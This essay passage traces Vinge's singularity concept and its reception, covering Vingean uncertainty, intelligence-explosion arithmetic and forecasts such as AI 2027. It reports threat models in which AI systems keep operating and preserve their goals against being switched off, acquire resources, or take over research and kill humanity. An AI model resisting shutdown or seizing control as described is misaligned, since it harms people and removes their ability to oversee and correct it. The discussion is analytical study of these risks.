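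The prisoner has what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality running faster. Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight even after experiencing a thousand years of life. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows, so that a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought such an era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and lasting minds.

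People could predict a good deal about a weakly superhuman mind, since it would think much like a person with more time. Vinge's claim that the future becomes unknowable therefore depends on strongly superhuman minds, and he supports it with an analogy to animals.

The essay is also darker than the novel. The most persuasive speaker in *Marooned in Realtime* finds it absurd to call humanity's disappearance an extinction. In 1993, Vinge gave the physical extinction of the human race as the first example of how bad the new era could be, and added that it might not be the scariest possibility. The new minds might treat people as people treat animals. They might also use human-level minds as components, some so single-mindedly devoted to their task that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today. A colonist who accepted this account would have no reason to assume that the missing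 billions were better off.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer than building intelligent machines, but he admitted that he could not show this. One of his informal reviewers objected that amplification would create a sinister elite. The novel had already illustrated this danger with its high-techs, who have headbands and private armies. People also carry the effects of millions of years of deadly competition, which a mind built from scratch might not.

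### Signs that it is not coming

If the future after a singularity is unknowable, people can test the prediction that one will happen only by watching what leads up to it. In the mid-1990s, Wired asked Vinge what time he would visit if he could travel there and back, and he chose fifty years ahead. By then, he said, either the singularity would have happened or people would probably know in detail why it could not.

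His 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, describes the second outcome as an "Age of Failed Dreams". Nobody learns to write software that makes proper use of the hardware. Bigger and bigger projects fail, until no amount of money can hide the failures. Buyers lose interest in faster chips, and Moore's law ends for lack of demand, perhaps before reaching any physical limit. He imagines nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity is.

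Vinge then sketched three long futures without a singularity. Nuclear powers might go back to threatening each other with annihilation. In a golden age, population would fall peacefully and everyone would live well. In what he called the Wheel of Time, which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilization would repeatedly collapse and recover. His remedy was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, partly for safety and partly because humanity has only one history to learn from, and many separate civilizations could compare theirs. As in 2005, he considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

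Vinge had proposed a more specific test in 1998. He expected progress to stall if engineers kept writing software whose every step they had determined. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he thought a singularity was likely, and that within ten or fifteen years biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. This was a good forecast. Since about 2012, developers have made their most capable systems by training neural networks on data, and they often have to test a finished network to find out what it can do. But the forecast was about the approach to a singularity, so its success doesn't support his claim that people can know nothing about what comes after.

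### Hanson asks for an argument

In 1998 Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed the Great Filter, tried to get Vinge's idea examined properly. According to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited many people to comment, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson. In September, Vinge and the commentators joined an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to improve human beings through technology.

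Hanson objected most to Vinge's phrase "completely unknowable". Vinge had compared people facing greater minds to goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything, whereas humans have general language and can reason about many kinds of minds. People can also get very stupid computers to handle nearly anything by explaining it in enough detail, and large groups manage systems that no single member understands. Hanson therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has, and saw no sign of a point beyond which they could predict nothing.

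His argument is strong when someone is available to explain, but a person may be able to follow a proof that he could never have found. Vinge's survivors have no teacher and would have to invent the necessary concepts themselves, from a few machines and ruins.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected on practical grounds that if people could know nothing about the world after a singularity, they would have no reason to steer towards a good one, because they could not foresee the effects of their actions. He thought they could predict a great deal. A superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and arrange matter to suit whatever values its makers had given it. It could fill the universe with park benches if that were its sole purpose. People should therefore try to predict the future by finding out what the makers will value. Bostrom acknowledged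 that the makers might make a serious mistake and give it values they had not intended, in which case knowing the makers would not help much.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) took up the comparison with animals on the mailing list. Hal Finney, a programmer, pointed out that insects predict people rather well in the ways that matter to insects. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom do try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living alongside people. People might likewise predict a few simple things about greater minds without understanding their thoughts. The butterfly has an advantage, though, because natural selection has adapted its instincts to large animals over millions of years, while nobody has yet lived alongside a superhuman mind.

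Another member, Damien Sullivan, argued that something like a singularity had already happened. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Passengers can reasonably predict that their plane will land in the right city, which is usually all they want to know.

In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any in the past. His intuition still favoured the stronger version of his position, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He described a mind that would fit Hanson's view, whose conscious self might be hardly deeper than a person's but which had extraordinary intuition from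 a vast number of unconscious processes. Readers could imagine being such a creature, because their own conscious thoughts are probably a small part of what goes on in their heads.

Vinge also withdrew part of his novel's case. He recalled saying somewhere, or putting in "the mouth of a character (which is always safer)", that people after a singularity could achieve any goal whose success they could measure objectively, which is the central claim of the extrapolation speech. But he accepted the physicist Michael Nielsen's examples of clear goals that nobody could ever reach. He also told the novelist David Brin that intelligence might be a "self-lethal adaptation", and that this would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity would, though he had told Wired the opposite a few years before.

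Hanson ended up frustrated, concluding on the mailing list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This was a little unfair, since Vinge had just ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome and the failure of software engineers to manage complexity as the second most likely. But under the modest claim he was now defending, a historian could still find out whether humanity lived or died, and a novelist could still write about greater minds, as Vinge had been doing in his Zones of Thought novels. He agreed with Hanson that people should speculate, and wrote that if the transition was slow, doing so would be a matter of life and death.

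### Three ideas with one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence, joined the 1998 discussion at eighteen. On the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007), he complained that people had mashed three ideas into "Singularity paste". He stated a core claim and a strong claim for each idea.

| Idea | Core claim | Strong claim |
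|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will change faster than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | The process speeds up until minds are vastly more powerful than human ones |

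Yudkowsky associated the first idea with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the second with Vinge, and the third with Good and himself. The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099 is predicting what superhuman engineers will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The forecast would also underestimate progress if an intelligence explosion happened before then.

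The speech in *Marooned in Realtime* draws on all three ideas. Someone who accepts the first idea could object that the speaker stops trusting the curve just where it becomes interesting. By 1998, Vinge would not fully defend the strong event-horizon claim either.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a reference site about AI safety, uses Deep Blue to distinguish predicting an agent's actions from predicting their outcome. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its exact moves, but they knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being less confident about a smarter agent's actions and more confident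 about where those actions will lead.

Chess players can put a number on their confidence. Under the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, and a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With an advantage of 800 points, this becomes

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 99 points, for instance by winning 98 and drawing two.

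Suppose a spectator has a 90% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, which would be remarkably good. Over a game of forty moves, the chance of guessing every one is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If the spectator is right only half the time, the chance is about one in a trillion. In either case, the spectator can be nearly certain who will win before the game begins.

This confidence requires more than knowing how likely each move is. Arbital describes a hypothetical program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The spectator then has the same expectations for either program's next move, but only Deep Blue is likely to win. If Deep Blue plays a move to which the spectator gave a 2% chance, it has probably found something the spectator missed, whereas the spectator should expect the same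 move from RandomBlue to be a blunder.

An Elo prediction depends on a known goal and a record of past games. A chess program is also confined to the board. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do within the game, but knows that it won't knock over the board. People who face a greater mind in the real world have no such assurance. Brierson would have a further difficulty because, according to the extrapolation speech, the missing people came to have goals he could not understand.

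The problem matters to safety researchers because machines may one day design other machines. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that an agent must decide whether to approve a smarter successor without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do. The agent would have to judge the successor's design, as Deep Blue's programmers judged how their machine searched for moves. Researchers call this reasoning Vingean reflection and have tried to make it mathematically precise, but Arbital describes that work as only slowly getting started.

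### When nobody knows the goal

Arbital introduces instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, with an example in which explorers find a huge alien machine and have no idea what it is for. They might still notice pipes made of a metal hard enough to keep its shape, and superconducting cables that waste no power. From these they could conclude that somebody intelligent had built the machine and that it needed energy.

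The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), and Bostrom developed it in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). An agent that wants park benches and one that wants mathematical proofs will both get more of what they want if they keep operating, keep their present goals, become more capable and acquire energy and materials. If the thesis is right, people can predict the broad behaviour of a greater mind even when they cannot understand its purpose. The prediction is worrying, since people also need energy and materials and might try to switch the machine off.

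The thesis also fits badly with the untouched Earth that Vinge's survivors find, unless the greater minds died, took what they needed from somewhere else or stopped wanting more.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He supposed that chance determines what an agent wants, and asked which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and keep more choices open for later, but he found no tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the expectation that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

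This weakens the claim that nearly any goal would be enough. It has less bearing on the machines people actually build, because developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems to finish long, difficult tasks, and money and computing power help with most of those. A prediction about such a machine would have to be based on how its developers trained it, and could be wrong if the training hadn't worked as intended.

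### The passage that converted Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky (1998) describes the passage by Vinge that changed his life in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing list message from the second day of the open discussion. He had borrowed Vinge's story collection *True Names... and Other Dangers* (1987) from a library, and in the second paragraph of page 47 he read that human history would reach a kind of singularity. He first thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", but by 1998 he thought much of it was wrong.

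Arbital quotes more of the passage, from the same page and with the same wording, but Yudkowsky wrote for that site, so it is hardly an independent check. In the passage, Vinge comments on "Bookworm, Run!", the story about the chimpanzee, and calls the singularity "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". The same words appear in the novel's speech, which Raulerson reprints in his *Introduction*.

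The comment ends with the prediction that the world will "pass beyond our understanding", while the novel's speaker ends by saying that the new models "are beyond our intelligence". The novel therefore gives a reason for the failure: the survivors aren't clever enough. Most of the rest of the 1987 sentence comes almost word for word from Vinge's 1983 *Omni* piece. He seems to have removed the comparison with a black hole and added the line from the novel. Yudkowsky thus read words that had already appeared in *Marooned in Realtime*, where a character uses them to explain the past and other characters disagree. In the comment, Vinge was using them to predict the real future.

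Some people did take the idea from the novel. Stewart Brand's chapter for the Long Now Foundation quotes the novel's version, including its ending, and reports that the computer designer Danny Hillis and many others had adopted Vinge's term. Max More and Hal Finney, both participants in the 1998 discussion, had read the book. But safety researchers' ideas come mostly from Vinge's other writing. Arbital's account of Vingean uncertainty begins with the 1987 comment, and Hanson's contributors argued mainly about the 1993 essay and Vinge's interviews. The novel's characters try to understand greater minds after those minds have gone, while researchers who want to make a machine safe have to do so beforehand.

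Yudkowsky's conclusions changed more than once. When he first read Vinge, he was sure that greater minds would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. In September 1998 he continued to expect them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He still wanted to create them, and wrote that his dedication hardly depended on the odds. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after Vinge's term and later renamed MIRI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for a halt to developing such minds.

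### The forecast since Vinge's death

Vinge died in March 2024, with more than six years left in the window he had predicted. A year later the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, which continues the story past the point where Campbell had said nobody could write it. In it, an imaginary company called OpenBrain lets its machines take over its research, and they become superhuman before the end of 2027. The machines kill humanity with biological weapons in 2030 in one ending, while in the other people slow development in time to keep control.

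Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe the machines' goals and actions but mostly leave out their thinking. They predict the outcome and invent the steps that lead to it. They also called their task impossible and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. In his 2005 talk to computing professionals, Vinge had advised people to work out a variety of credible scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. By that standard, one story with two endings covers few possibilities. A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be entirely correct.

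Other writers doubt that a singularity is coming. The science writer Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), argues that exponential trends always end and that a wish to escape death helps sustain belief in the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) examines the record of Kurzweil, who expects a machine to do anything a human can by 2029. He also expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billion times by merging with machines. Kurzweil rated his past predictions as 86 percent accurate, but some independent estimates are much lower. This is a good reason to distrust his dates, though it counts less against Vinge, whose argument would still hold if progress levelled off after machines had passed human intelligence.

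Whether they will do so quickly depends on whether machines can improve machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, which work through better software, better chip designs and making more chips. Forethought expects AI to take over software work first. That loop would also be the fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

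Yudkowsky's 2007 post gives a condition for an explosion, which is that each improvement must lead on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. Call the average k. If k is less than 1, a single improvement leads in the end to a total of

1 + k + k² + ... = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 improvements when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and it has no limit when k is 1 or more. AI could therefore speed up AI research considerably without starting a process that keeps itself going.

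In October 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting the first goal would not show that k had reached 1, because an assistant can save researchers much time and still leave them with the slowest part of the work.

Suppose, for illustration, that machines could instantly do the tasks that fill a quarter of a laboratory's working time, while everything else took as long as before. The work would then take 75% as long, so it would go about 1.33 times as fast. If the machines took over 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and the tenth that people still did would prevent any further gain.

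Hanson pointed out in 1998 that computers had already made engineers much more productive without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder at the same time. The problems that remain for smarter machines may likewise be harder, so k could begin above 1 and later fall below it.

In the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky argued that past rates of progress were a poor guide because unenhanced human minds had produced them. Once technology could raise intelligence, he said, positive feedback would make progress much faster. Sullivan objected that computers had already helped those minds a good deal, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He thought the obvious next step was for machines to come up with the ideas too, but saw no reason why that should make growth explosive rather than exponential.
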